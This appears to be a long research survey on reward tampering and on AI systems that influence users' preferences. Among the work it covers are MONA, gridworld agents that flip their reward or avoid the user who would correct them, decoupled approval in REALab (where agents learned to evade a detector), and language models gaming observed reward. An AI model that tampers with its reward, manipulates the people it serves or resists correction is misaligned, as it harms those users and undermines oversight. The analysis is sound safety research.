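Learning the approval term is harder. Heath replaced DeepMind's exact forecast with classifiers trained on examples of play. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails to do anything useful has also had little chance to learn the hack. These were short pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. One of the classifiers also learned to recognise hacking from labelled examples,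 so somebody had to know what the hack looked like, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the evaluator isn't supposed to need that knowledge.

### Deceiving the evaluator in one step

MONA does not prevent tricks that work in a single step. In the programming experiment, an agent could skip the trivial tests and write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Flattery also takes only one step. Under Theorem 3.1, the agent still has a control incentive over its current approval, so it can gain by making the evaluator believe that an action will turn out well.

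To reduce flattery, another group proposed in 2025 that evaluators see the simulated results of advice before rating it. Farquhar and colleagues object that this lets outcomes back into the approval term, which is what allowed the loan agent to cheat. Evaluators who see the results are harder to deceive about a single step, but their ratings then give the agent a reason to arrange those results. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep the results out and use other methods to catch single-step tricks, arguing that these are often easier to detect.

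The size of a step therefore matters a lot. Farquhar and colleagues suggest natural units such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website, and say a step should be too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage within it. Sedating the user might take three steps: finding a drug, ordering it, and putting it in her tea. An evaluator could reject any of them. But if the assistant could change her mind about sedation with one very persuasive message, shorter steps wouldn't help.

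The timing of the rating also matters. If an AI with a horizon of one collects the rating before it acts, it leaves natural Bob alone, because he rates conspiracy theories at −100 and doing nothing at +10. If it collects the rating afterward, a newly converted Bob gives the theories +100, so the AI does better by converting him. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate finished replies, can resemble this second case. Collecting the rating beforehand doesn't protect Bob if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives. He then rates more theories at +100 and stopping at −100, so the AI keeps him as he is.

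## Does scoring outcomes by people's present preferences remove the incentive?

Shortening the horizon stops an AI from benefiting later by changing someone's mind, but it also limits how far ahead the AI can plan. Present-preference scoring keeps the long horizon, but the AI judges every future outcome by the preferences the person holds when it chooses its plan. If the assistant considers sedating its user, it may predict that she will be content afterwards, but it scores that future by her preferences today.

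This reverses the result for Bob. Over three steps, his natural self's ratings total −300 for showing him conspiracy theories and 30 for leaving him alone, and the gap widens with more steps.

### A machine that can edit its own goal

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, according to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021). In 2007 he was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own source code, including the part that calculates reward, so an agent could give itself a perfect score by editing the calculation. Schmidhuber proposed that the agent simulate possible futures and evaluate them with its current reward function. Daniel Dewey discussed a similar method in 2011, and Abram Demski took up the idea in the essay "Stable Pointers to Value".

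At time k, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), summed from t = k + 1 to m

Here S_t is the state of the world at time t, Θ_t is the setting of the reward function at that time, and m is the last step. Schmidhuber's agent tries to maximise

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), summed over the same steps

Only the subscript on Θ is different. An ordinary agent can raise its total by changing Θ_t so that the function rewards whatever will happen anyway. Schmidhuber's agent can't, because its total uses only Θ_k, which is already fixed when it acts. Everitt and colleagues call this approach current-RF (reward function) optimization.

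### Rocks and diamonds

The experiment compares several agents in a small grid that contains a diamond, two rocks, a goal area and a user. The agent moves objects by pushing them. At each step it gets points for every diamond and rock in the goal area. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, determine what a diamond and a rock are worth. The user wants diamonds, but the numbers start wrong, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the numbers. The agent can also step on two squares that each flip the sign of one number.

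| Agent | What it does about the user and the numbers | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will actually receive | Sets both numbers to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Scores by its present numbers and plans for its own later change of goal | Avoids the user and leaves the numbers alone | Rocks |
| Scores by its present numbers and ignores its own later change of goal | Neither avoids the user nor flips the numbers | Diamonds |
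| Tries to learn what the user intends | Goes to the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

These are deductions about perfectly optimal agents, not results from training.

The agent that plans for its own change predicts that, if it passes the user, it will later collect the diamond and remove any rocks. By its present numbers, a diamond in the goal area loses a point per step, while two rocks would earn two points. It therefore walks around the user and collects rocks for good. Scoring outcomes by present preferences removes the agent's reason to flip the numbers, but gives it a reason to stop anyone from correcting them. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would generally want to preserve their goals in this way.

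The same thing could happen with the assistant. Suppose its user currently wants it to send letters without showing her the drafts, and a cautious friend is about to change her mind. If the assistant will obey whatever she wants next week, and plans for that, it has a reason to keep the friend away. It might isolate her to preserve her current preferences, even though it wouldn't drug her to change them.

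The agent that ignores its own change chooses each action as if it would keep using its current numbers until the end, although it won't. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong used a similar method to design agents that don't resist interruption. In the grid, the user stands on the shortest route to the diamond and rocks, and the agent that ignores its own change has no reason to take a longer one. It passes the user, gets the correct numbers and starts collecting diamonds.

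The agent's success depends on where the user is standing. If the user were in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would collect rocks. It also wouldn't protect the numbers from an accident or, in the assistant's case, the user's preferences from a stranger with a drug. Everitt and colleagues present this as a choice between protecting the reward function and letting the user change it. They add that developers may get either behaviour without choosing it, because some standard learning algorithms seem to plan for such changes and others seem to ignore them.

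### When the reward function is somebody's mind

The agent that ignores its own change has no reason to influence its reward function if that function is private and state-based. A private function can affect the world only through the agent's actions. With a state-based function, rewards depend on the state of the world and not on what the reward function is at the time. For the agent that plans for its own change, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the function carries no information about what will happen in the world. That agent's only possible reason to influence the function is then to preserve it.

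A file on a server could satisfy all three assumptions, but a person's mind is not private, because people act on their preferences. Suppose the user wants to finish a marathon but hates training. The assistant could plan a schedule that she will ignore, or it could change her so that she loves running. Judged by what she wants now, the second plan is better, because she will then train. She might be grateful for that. But a user who wants fewer quarrels at home could also get them if the assistant made her meek. In both cases the assistant changes the user because of what she will then do, not to get better ratings, and scoring outcomes by her present preferences does not remove that reason.

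People also have preferences about their own minds. A smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes, and most parents want to go on loving their children. Such preferences violate the state-based assumption, but they may make the user safer. If her present preferences covered only the outside world, sedating her would not lower the score as long as her letters went out and her bills got paid. The assistant would have no reason to sedate her to improve her ratings, but it would also have no reason to avoid sedating her as a side effect of some other plan. Her present objection to being drugged protects her because it is a preference about her own future mind.

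A user's preferences can also reveal facts about the world. If she suddenly wants an umbrella, she has probably seen the forecast. An assistant that learns about the world from her requests may therefore have a reason to provoke her to see how she reacts. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar incentive and point out that the agent that ignores its own change avoids this incentive, because it plans as if it would never see the later preferences.

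They acknowledge that the assumptions often won't fully hold, and recommend judging case by case how much that matters. It may matter very little for a program that stores its reward function on a separate computer. But an assistant that talks to its user all day works largely by affecting what she believes and does.

### Fooling a judge that never changes

An agent with no incentive to change its reward function may still have an incentive to change the function's input. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby squares, and its reward function takes that same view as input. The agent can add fake diamonds to this view, much like taping pictures to a camera lens. An ordinary agent fills its view with fakes and walks to the goal area. Scoring by the present reward function doesn't help, because that function also counts the fakes.

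Hibbard's frozen recogniser from 2001 had this weakness. In 2012 he proposed remedying this kind of problem by scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent that has taped pictures to its lens still believes the goal area is empty, so it gets no points. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, and further training can change how the agent represents them.

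If the score comes from the user's own mind, sedating her changes the judge. If it comes from an approval model that reads her face and messages, sedation only misleads the model by changing its inputs, so freezing the model does not help. Even an approval model that reads the assistant's actual beliefs must have learned the right concept of approval, and a strong search can still exploit its mistakes about her present preferences.

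### Learning what she would have wanted

The agent in the last row of the table treats the user's intention as a fixed fact it doesn't yet know, and the user's actions as evidence of that intention. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. Under assumptions like the earlier ones, the agent's only possible reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. It can't change the intention, so it gains nothing by flipping numbers.

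How well this protects a real user depends on how the assistant interprets evidence. Suppose it puts the odds that she would want to be sedated at 1 to 99, and assumes that people say yes to things they want 90% of the time and to things they don't want 10% of the time. Each yes then multiplies the odds by nine, so three yeses from a sedated user raise the probability from 1% to about 88%. If the assistant knew that sedated people say yes to anything, her answers would not change the odds.

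An assistant with the mistaken assumption wouldn't sedate her to make her say yes, since it expects her to say no. But if she were drugged for some other reason, it would draw the wrong conclusion. It couldn't correct this mistake from experience alone, because it never observes her true intention and so can't compare it with her answers. The designers have to specify in advance how intentions produce behaviour, and Everitt and colleagues note that the usual assumption, that people act more or less rationally, doesn't cover people the agent has tampered with. They also warn that an agent that seeks information might interrogate the user by force.

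Counterfactual scoring avoids having to specify this. The agent optimises the reward function the user would have given it if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the numbers to favour diamonds, so it collects diamonds. For the assistant, a safe policy might be to spend a month drafting only the letters its user asks for and showing her every draft. The assistant would serve the preferences she would have had at the end of that month. Sedating her today can't change those preferences, because nobody sedates her in the imagined month.

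The method needs good predictions of something that never happened. The agent can learn to make them if the causes of people's requests work the same way in the real and imagined cases. The agent may also ignore a real correction. Suppose the assistant tries something bold that the safe policy would never have included, and its user tells it to stop. The assistant may disregard her because she wouldn't have said this in the imagined month. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues suggest designing the agent to ignore the effects of any change to its learning process when it plans, so that it has no reason to resist the user replacing that process.

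Carroll and colleagues examine a similar method, in which the AI judges each moment by the preferences the person would have had by then if the AI had done nothing. This accounts for changes of mind that would have happened without the AI. But the AI gets no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have reached alone, which is much of what a teacher or therapist is for.

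### Rating one action while taking another

Engineers could also change how they collect ratings. Collecting each rating before the agent acts would stop an action from corrupting its own rating, but a person would have to answer before every step, which would be slow. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose a faster version in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks for a rating of the other, and learns only from that rating.

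Suppose honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 points to the next rating. An agent rated on the actions it takes gets 1 for work and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. The table shows the ratings when the two draws are independent.

| | Asked about work | Asked about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actually works | 1 | 0 |
| Agent actually tampers | 11 | 10 |
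| Average, if it tampers half the time | 6 | 5 |

Tampering inflates both columns equally, so work keeps its one-point lead. Uesato and colleagues prove this for a method that adjusts the probability π(k | s) of choosing action k in state s. If δ is the honest rating and c is the amount added by tampering, the average adjustment is

E[(δ + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ ∇ log π(k | s)]

The c drops out because it depends on the action taken, which was drawn independently of k, and the average of ∇ log π(k | s) is zero.

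The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount whatever the question. A sedated user who gives everything a 10 doesn't quite fit this assumption, but work would still win in the example, by 5.5 to 5. A user whom the assistant has converted to sedation is a harder case. She might rate sedation at 20 and still rate work at 1. If she is converted half the time, sedation averages 10 and work averages 1. Sedation wins if she is converted more than 5% of the time, so one permanent conversion would be enough.

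Uesato and colleagues call an action like this self-aggrandising, because it raises the ratings for questions about itself. They suspect the method can still work if the agent is unlikely enough to choose such an action, but they leave the proof to future work.

### Feedback made of blocks

They tested the method in *REALab*, a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe in a companion paper. Most simulations deliver rewards to the agent through a channel it can't alter. In REALab, the feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can pick up. Kumar and colleagues compare the set-up to a personal assistant and its user. The blocks stand for the user's preferences and feedback, and moving them stands for corrupting the user.

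In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each and then opens a door to reach a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent read was ever off by more than 10 points.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
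| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on feedback it couldn't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning and policy gradient are two standard training methods. The agent in the last row had no reason to move the blocks, so its 6% is a fair estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The agent trained using decoupled approval with policy gradient matched that rate.

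The agents that learned from approval of their own actions were short-sighted, like the MONA agents of Farquhar and colleagues. They gathered apples properly until their route took them next to a block, and then they grabbed it. Their short horizon removed any reason to cross the room to tamper, but not the reason to do so when a block was within reach. Decoupling removed most of the remaining incentive to tamper.

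The detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent hadn't trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These are good results for the method, though each is an average of only two training runs, and the approval came from a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. A person rating an assistant would make mistakes and would have to imagine the results of actions the assistant didn't take. The blocks are also an easy stand-in for a mind, because they don't act on the values they store and moving them can't make them prefer being moved.

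### Tests in 2026

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) write in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* that earlier work on scoring by an agent's present values included no practical evaluation. Their agent decides which experiences to learn from. When a reward differs from what it expected, the agent trains one copy of itself with the new experience and another without it. It then uses its present values to estimate how well each copy would do, and keeps the experience only if the copy trained on it would do at least as well as the other.

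In one version of the rocks and diamonds environment, a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10, although the designers still want diamonds. The ordinary agent learned to exploit the false reward. The filtering agent predicted that learning from the rocks would lead to behaviour it currently scored badly, so it discarded those experiences and kept collecting diamonds. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, it ended up performing about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

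Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the agent's estimates are always within ε of the true value, accepting an experience can make its behaviour at most 2ε worse than it would have been without that experience. The bound applies to each experience separately, and an agent accepts a great many.

The agent has to start with good values. In the gridworlds, it first trained in a version where the hack was impossible. If its early training had taught it to value rocks, the filter would presumably throw out the experiences that could correct it, much like the agent that walks around the user. In most of the experiments, the agent could also use the true rules of its environment to predict what each copy would do, and nobody has such rules for a person.

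That work did not test the filter on language models, but in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models text versions of similar gridworlds. In one, stepping into a bucket makes every tomato plant look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on the number of tomatoes actually watered. The prompts didn't explain the goal, so some of the gap may reflect confusion. Training smaller models further on the observed reward widened the gap between observed and intended performance.

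None of these models used present-preference scoring, so the results show how language models behave without it. In a game about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent safety score by walking straight into the square that could shut it down. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the square for an item to collect. An agent that ignores its own future changes would also accept interruption, so someone testing present-preference scoring couldn't distinguish that agent from a confused one by behaviour alone.

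### Present preferences that are already bad

Engineers already do something close to present-preference scoring when they train a reward model on a user's ratings, freeze it, and then train an assistant on long simulated conversations. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained this way for a man called Charlie, who approved of some unhealthy thought patterns when he gave his ratings. The chatbot learns to encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

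They call this lock-in. If an AI first meets Bob when he is a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one. If he recovers by chance, it will convert him back, because it still scores the future by the preferences it first recorded. Asking him again every few months what he wants may not help, because if the AI has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will probably ask for more theories.

An AI that scores outcomes by a person's present preferences can also have reason to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek has the ambition, above all others, to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI could motivate him. Once he is living as a poet, he hates it. By his original preferences, the best plan is still to make him a poet and keep him one, although he will rate every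 later step at −10. The AI has no control incentive over this change in his preferences, because it doesn't need him to hate poetry, but it still has an influence incentive, because every optimal plan brings the change about.

How bad this is depends partly on how long the AI keeps using the old preferences. Carroll and colleagues consider an AI that always uses Derek's initial preferences. Everitt and colleagues describe a method in which the AI uses the preferences he has at each step, so it would push him into poetry and then, once he hated it, help him leave. An AI that plans for this change in his preferences would have a reason to prevent it, perhaps by keeping him too busy to notice how unhappy he is.

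An AI that ignores the change has no such reason, but it also can't predict where its help will lead. Suppose the user asks for something mild to help her relax, and each dose makes her want a slightly stronger one. Every day the assistant plans as if it would serve that day's preferences from then on, and she approves. After a year she could be on the drip, which she would have refused on the first day, even though the assistant never tried to change what she wanted.

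## Which changes to a person's preferences count as tampering?

The user who took a slightly stronger dose each day agreed to every dose, and by the end of the year she might sincerely say she was glad. Sedating her so that she rates letters more highly would clearly be tampering, because it changes her mind instead of doing the task. But people go to teachers, therapists and advisers partly because they hope their wishes will change, so changing someone's mind is often what those professionals are asked to do.

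### Talking people into the drip

Loosemore faced a gentler version of the drip story in the online debate about his paper. He accepted that Buddhist monks who asked an AI to help them reach a similar state would be making their own decision. His critic claimed that an AI could use "choice engineering" on everybody else until they aspired to that state too, and that a smart enough AI wouldn't need violence.

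Loosemore answered that there was no evidence an AI could do this. He also said the critic had rigged the scenario. If the AI asked people beforehand, he argued, they would refuse to let it use choice engineering to win consent they would otherwise withhold, and the code that checks plans against people's wishes would then stop it.

The second answer is good because it asks for consent to the whole programme, not just to each small step. But the critic doubted that people could understand what a very advanced AI was asking, and he gave an example that starts without any advanced technique. People agree to eat tasty food, and they might then agree to slightly tastier food, and so on, until they are stimulating their brains' pleasure centres directly, having consented at every step. Loosemore's next reply was about whether the critic could assume an all-powerful AI, and did not address the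 food example.

The food is a harder case because the assistant may have no plan to disclose. If it planned to lead its user from soup to the drip, it would have to ask her about that. But she might also end up on the drip if the assistant only looked for a slightly better dinner each day, and then it would have nothing more to tell her.

### The same request with two histories

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food.

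The assistant can understand both requests perfectly. It knows that she made the first to guard against requests like the second, and that she now wants a burger. Understanding her better doesn't settle what to do, because she has had two conflicting intentions and both were her own.

They then suppose that engineers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and that it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt, and she is truly satisfied. The Alice who made the first request would have been horrified. She could ask for fast food in exactly the same words whether she changed her own mind or the assistant changed it, so the assistant can't judge the request without considering how she came to make it.

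### Five ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for scoring an AI when people's preferences change. Real-time scoring, scoring by the person's initial preferences, and scoring one step at a time all allow some bad influence. The other five are in the table.

| Rule | How it scores a plan | Appeal | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | By the preferences the person ends up with | People often judge better in hindsight | It favours changing her into someone who approves of what the AI did |
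| Natural shifts | By the preferences she would have had at each moment without the AI | It allows for ordinary changes of mind | It gives no credit for helping her improve on those preferences, and can still make Derek a miserable poet |
| Constrained real-time | By her preferences at each moment, but only among plans that leave them to develop as they would have without the AI | It rules out influence | It rules out good influence too |
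| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that somebody has picked as the correct one | It works if the choice is right | Somebody has to choose, and satisfying those preferences may still change her |
| Unambiguous desirability | It allows only plans that every possible version of her rates at least as highly as inaction | No version of her would rather the AI had done nothing | A single version can veto a plan |

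If several plans pass the last test, the AI picks one that it can't improve for any version of her without making it worse for another.

Final reward is the easiest rule to use, since engineers only have to ask people afterwards, but it is also the most dangerous. It favours converting Bob even when the AI plans only one step ahead, just as collecting his rating after the AI acts does. It would also favour soothing Alice.

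Under natural shifts, how the assistant treats Alice depends on whether she would have gone back to fast food without its influence. Under the constrained rule, it must neither soothe her worries nor strengthen her resolve. Under the privileged rule, somebody has to decide which version of Alice is right. Under unambiguous desirability, the assistant must look for things that both versions would welcome, perhaps a healthy dinner that tastes like a burger.

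An assistant could apply natural shifts or the constrained rule to its own plans only if it could predict how Alice would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues assume the AI already knows every set of preferences the person could have and what would lead to each, but a real assistant would have to learn this. Even with perfect knowledge, the rules give different answers, so engineers couldn't choose a rule just by improving the assistant's predictions.

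### Why the cautious rules can recommend doing nothing

Each time the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories instead of doing nothing, his natural self's total falls by 110 points. That self therefore vetoes every plan that includes them, so under unambiguous desirability the AI can only do nothing.

This seems right for Bob, but the same calculation applies to the tired woman whose AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. Carroll and colleagues call her Diana. When tired, she rates a nudge as badly as natural Bob rates the theories, so she vetoes it and the trainer doesn't nudge her.

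The two cases have identical numbers, so an AI following a rule based only on those numbers can't protect Bob and nudge Diana. Anyone who thinks the AI should treat them differently must have another reason, such as that the theories are false or that tiredness distorts Diana's judgement. Carroll and colleagues grant that the ratings could in principle include everything relevant, but doubt that anyone could collect it all in practice. They also point out that Diana might have good reason to want to be left alone.

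The rule also gives a veto to every version of a person that the AI could bring about, including versions it doesn't intend to bring about. If the assistant could talk its user into hating letters, that possible version of her could veto the letters she wants today. A more persuasive AI could bring about more such versions, so the rule might allow it to do less.

The constrained rule can be just as restrictive. If it covers beliefs as well as preferences, the assistant can't tell its user that her train is late unless she would have found out anyway. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief alone shouldn't usually count as a change in preferences, but they say the two are difficult to separate.

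Unambiguous desirability isn't even reliably cautious. In another of their examples, which they admit is implausible, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three. He always falls one short of his target, so he drinks two. Every version of him would rather he drank two than one, so the rule recommends making him anxious. But his rating of his situation falls from −1 to −5, because he is missing a higher target and worrying about it. The rule doesn't count this drop because it never compares his old self's ratings with his new self's.

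Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful plan passes the test, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to weigh changing preferences.

### Removing the profit from changing someone

Engineers could also let the user's mind change but stop the assistant from benefiting from the change. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) develop this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* for what they call delicate states. A state is delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs may be an example.

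An ordinary agent scores an action a by U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is the delicate state after that action. An agent with a path-specific objective uses U(a, Z_ā) instead, where ā is some default action. It scores the other consequences of a as if the delicate state had developed the way it would after ā.

In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but someone is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate, so it calculates as if the person would still be there after a push. Pushing therefore gains it nothing, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it will take the short path.

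A path-specific objective goes further than scoring by present preferences. Scoring by present preferences left the assistant a reason to make its user love running, so that she would train for her marathon. With a path-specific objective, the assistant would predict her training as if she still hated running, so it would see no benefit in changing her.

But the method doesn't forbid the change. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which the simulated users became more interested in whatever they were shown. The method slowed this drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, but even random recommendations caused some.

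Farquhar and colleagues therefore add the condition that the delicate state must be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Political beliefs might be stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions, but they might not be if the articles someone finds most interesting also happen to radicalise him. They say that stability seems hard to prove.

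In the tasty food example, an assistant with this objective has no reason to increase its user's appetite so that later dinners will please her more. But a slightly tastier dinner still scores well tonight, and her appetite grows as a side effect. The method removes the motive for choice engineering but doesn't prevent her preferences from changing gradually.

It could also make a poor tutor, because it gets no credit for teaching a pupil to love music if the pupil's tastes are delicate. Engineers could decide that those tastes aren't delicate, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such decisions are ethical ones. An assistant could apply the method to its own plans if it had a good causal model of its user. But people's beliefs are hard to observe, and the required effects over several steps can't be measured by experiment alone, so the agent has to estimate them in simulation or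 with further assumptions.

### Earlier and later selves

Philosophers have long asked how to treat a person's earlier and later selves. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land and intends to give it to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. Parfit suggested that she might think she made the promise to the young man, so the older man can't release her from it. Alice's assistant is in much the same position as the wife. If it followed this reasoning, it would have to decide when Alice had changed enough to count as someone else, and a craving on a Friday night presumably wouldn't be enough.

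Consent in advance seems less decisive if L. A. Paul is right that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, can change what people value in ways they can't foresee. An assistant could then describe such a change honestly and its user still wouldn't know what she was agreeing to.

Richard Pettigrew considers how much weight a decision should give to past, present and future selves. An AI could easily use such weights if somebody supplied them. If Diana's trainer gives her tired self's ratings a weight of w and her energised self's a weight of 1 − w, a nudge scores −100w + 100(1 − w), and leaving her alone scores 10w − 100(1 − w). The nudge wins whenever w is below about 0.65. Equal weights would get Diana off the couch, but they would also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because his numbers are the same.

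*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that adding up separate selves ignores the unity that makes someone a person. It also distinguishes becoming better informed from changing one's values. If Alice wants fast food because her doctor has told her that the original diagnosis was wrong, only her information has improved. An assistant can try to satisfy the preferences she would have if she knew the facts or had thought harder about them. But people also change by drifting, by deliberately taking up a new way of life, or by adapting to oppressive or addictive surroundings. In those cases the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones.

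The assistant could use this distinction to approve some of its plans, such as correcting a false belief with good evidence. For the rest, it would need a way to tell legitimate changes of value from illegitimate ones, which Nora Ammann has looked for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite her work when they discuss people who change their values voluntarily, for instance by practising an art to appreciate it better. Someone who asks an assistant for help with this has chosen the change herself, which is a good reason to call it legitimate. But that doesn't settle what the assistant should do for Alice, who chose to eat well and has now chosen otherwise.

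Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI shouldn't target anyone's preferences. A general assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should agree on. In the paper's account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows exactly what someone wants. It helps her make hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. It respects her deeper values, which can take priority over what she asks for at the moment, and lets those values grow without manipulating or restricting them.

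Language models can compare a plan with standards like these more easily than they can calculate how every possible version of a person would rate it. Developers can also train them on people's judgements of good assistance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people who rate chatbots' replies already apply similar standards, since they usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless rather than whether it serves their own wishes. But *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most still relied heavily on preferences and didn't define values.

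But these standards conflict in Alice's case. Her deeper values may favour her assistant refusing to order the burger, while respect for her freedom to choose favours ordering it. And to avoid manipulating her, the assistant needs a way to tell what counts as manipulation.

### Can an assistant recognise its own manipulation?

Recent definitions of manipulation mostly concern how a person is influenced. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding in order to achieve a goal. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation in long conversations, counts influence as manipulation if it is strategic and covert, interferes with or bypasses rational deliberation, and serves the manipulator's goals. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says only that manipulation often works covertly, and gives emotional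 framing as an example of influence that doesn't depend on the merits of an argument.

These definitions suggest that an assistant could test a plan before acting by asking whether it would still work if the user knew what the assistant was doing and why. Ordinary teaching usually passes. Choice engineering fails if people would resist it once they knew about it, which is roughly Loosemore's point. The tasty food passes because the assistant hides nothing. But it isn't rational persuasion, because a dinner offers no evidence, and according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny.

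Whether a change counts as tampering also depends on the AI's motive. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI that nudges someone to stand up. The AI may be acting in her interests if it does this because her vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be manipulating her if it does this mainly to satisfy an insurer's rules. The paper concludes that current frameworks can't yet reliably distinguish support, persuasion and manipulation. An assistant also might not be a good judge of its own motives. The small model that Williams and colleagues trained nearly always explained its harmful replies as being for the user's own good.

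Researchers can also look for manipulation after the fact. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with chatbots, and its instructions for spotting distorted values require the user to connect her regret or discomfort to something the AI said. One sign is her saying that the AI talked her into a moral position. This requirement sensibly avoids false alarms but misses cases where persuasion succeeds so completely that nobody regrets it. An assistant that applied the same standard in advance, by predicting regret, would approve plans to persuade people that completely.

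*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more power an AI has over people's preferences, the less their choices prove that they are better off. It therefore recommends stronger safeguards as that power grows, including disclosure, reversibility and independent measures of well-being. Reversibility is the most useful of these for the tasty food. The assistant could check whether its user still enjoys an ordinary dinner, and suggest a month without the special ones before making them any tastier. This would catch a gradual loss of enjoyment that nobody planned. Reversibility can't be a strict rule, though, because some good changes, such as learning to read, can't be undone.

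People also have wishes about how their preferences change, which *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls preference-change preferences. Someone may be happy for a friend's arguments to change her politics but object to subliminal advertising that does the same. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such wishes directly, and suggest letting people rate the move from one set of preferences to another. An assistant could ask people about these wishes. Diana might agree at the weekend that her trainer should nudge her on Tuesday evenings, however tired she says she is. Alice made a similar arrangement when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests, but then changed her mind about that too.
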